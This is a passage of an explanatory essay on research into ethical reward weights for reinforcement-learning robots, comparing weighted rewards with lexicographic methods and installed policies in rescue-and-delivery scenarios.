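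Strict priority for ethics can be questionable. In another version, the person in the water can't get out but is in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route would let the robot deliver its parcel on the way. Both agents go straight to the rescue. Dargasz thinks the detour is probably permissible, and most people would presumably agree. The embedded agent even walks around the delivery point when it is one step away, most likely because a delivery ends the episode before the agent can rescue anyone.

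### Why not install the policy?

A designer who has the complete model needed to compute an exact weight could also give the agent the ethical-optimal policy directly. This would avoid training and the collisions a learner causes before it learns to avoid them.

As Dargasz explains their approach, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues design the environment and leave the agent free to learn in it with any standard algorithm. Using an ethical weight requires control only over the agent's rewards, while a lexicographic or constrained method requires control over how the agent learns, and an installed policy requires control over what it does.

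This is a good answer for a warehouse operator that lets other firms train their robots in its simulator, where it sets the rewards but can't inspect the robots' software. The robots may also work from camera images, in which case they couldn't use a table of actions for each state in the operator's model but could still learn from rewards. The operator could instead train the robots to imitate the computed policy, but only if the other firms agreed.

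However, this answer holds only if the operator sets or knows the whole reward, including the part for the agent's own task. If a firm privately adds a bonus for speed, the operator's calculation no longer applies, and the robot may get more reward by breaking a norm. Someone who has that much control over the reward and also builds the agent has little reason to prefer a weight to the finished policy.
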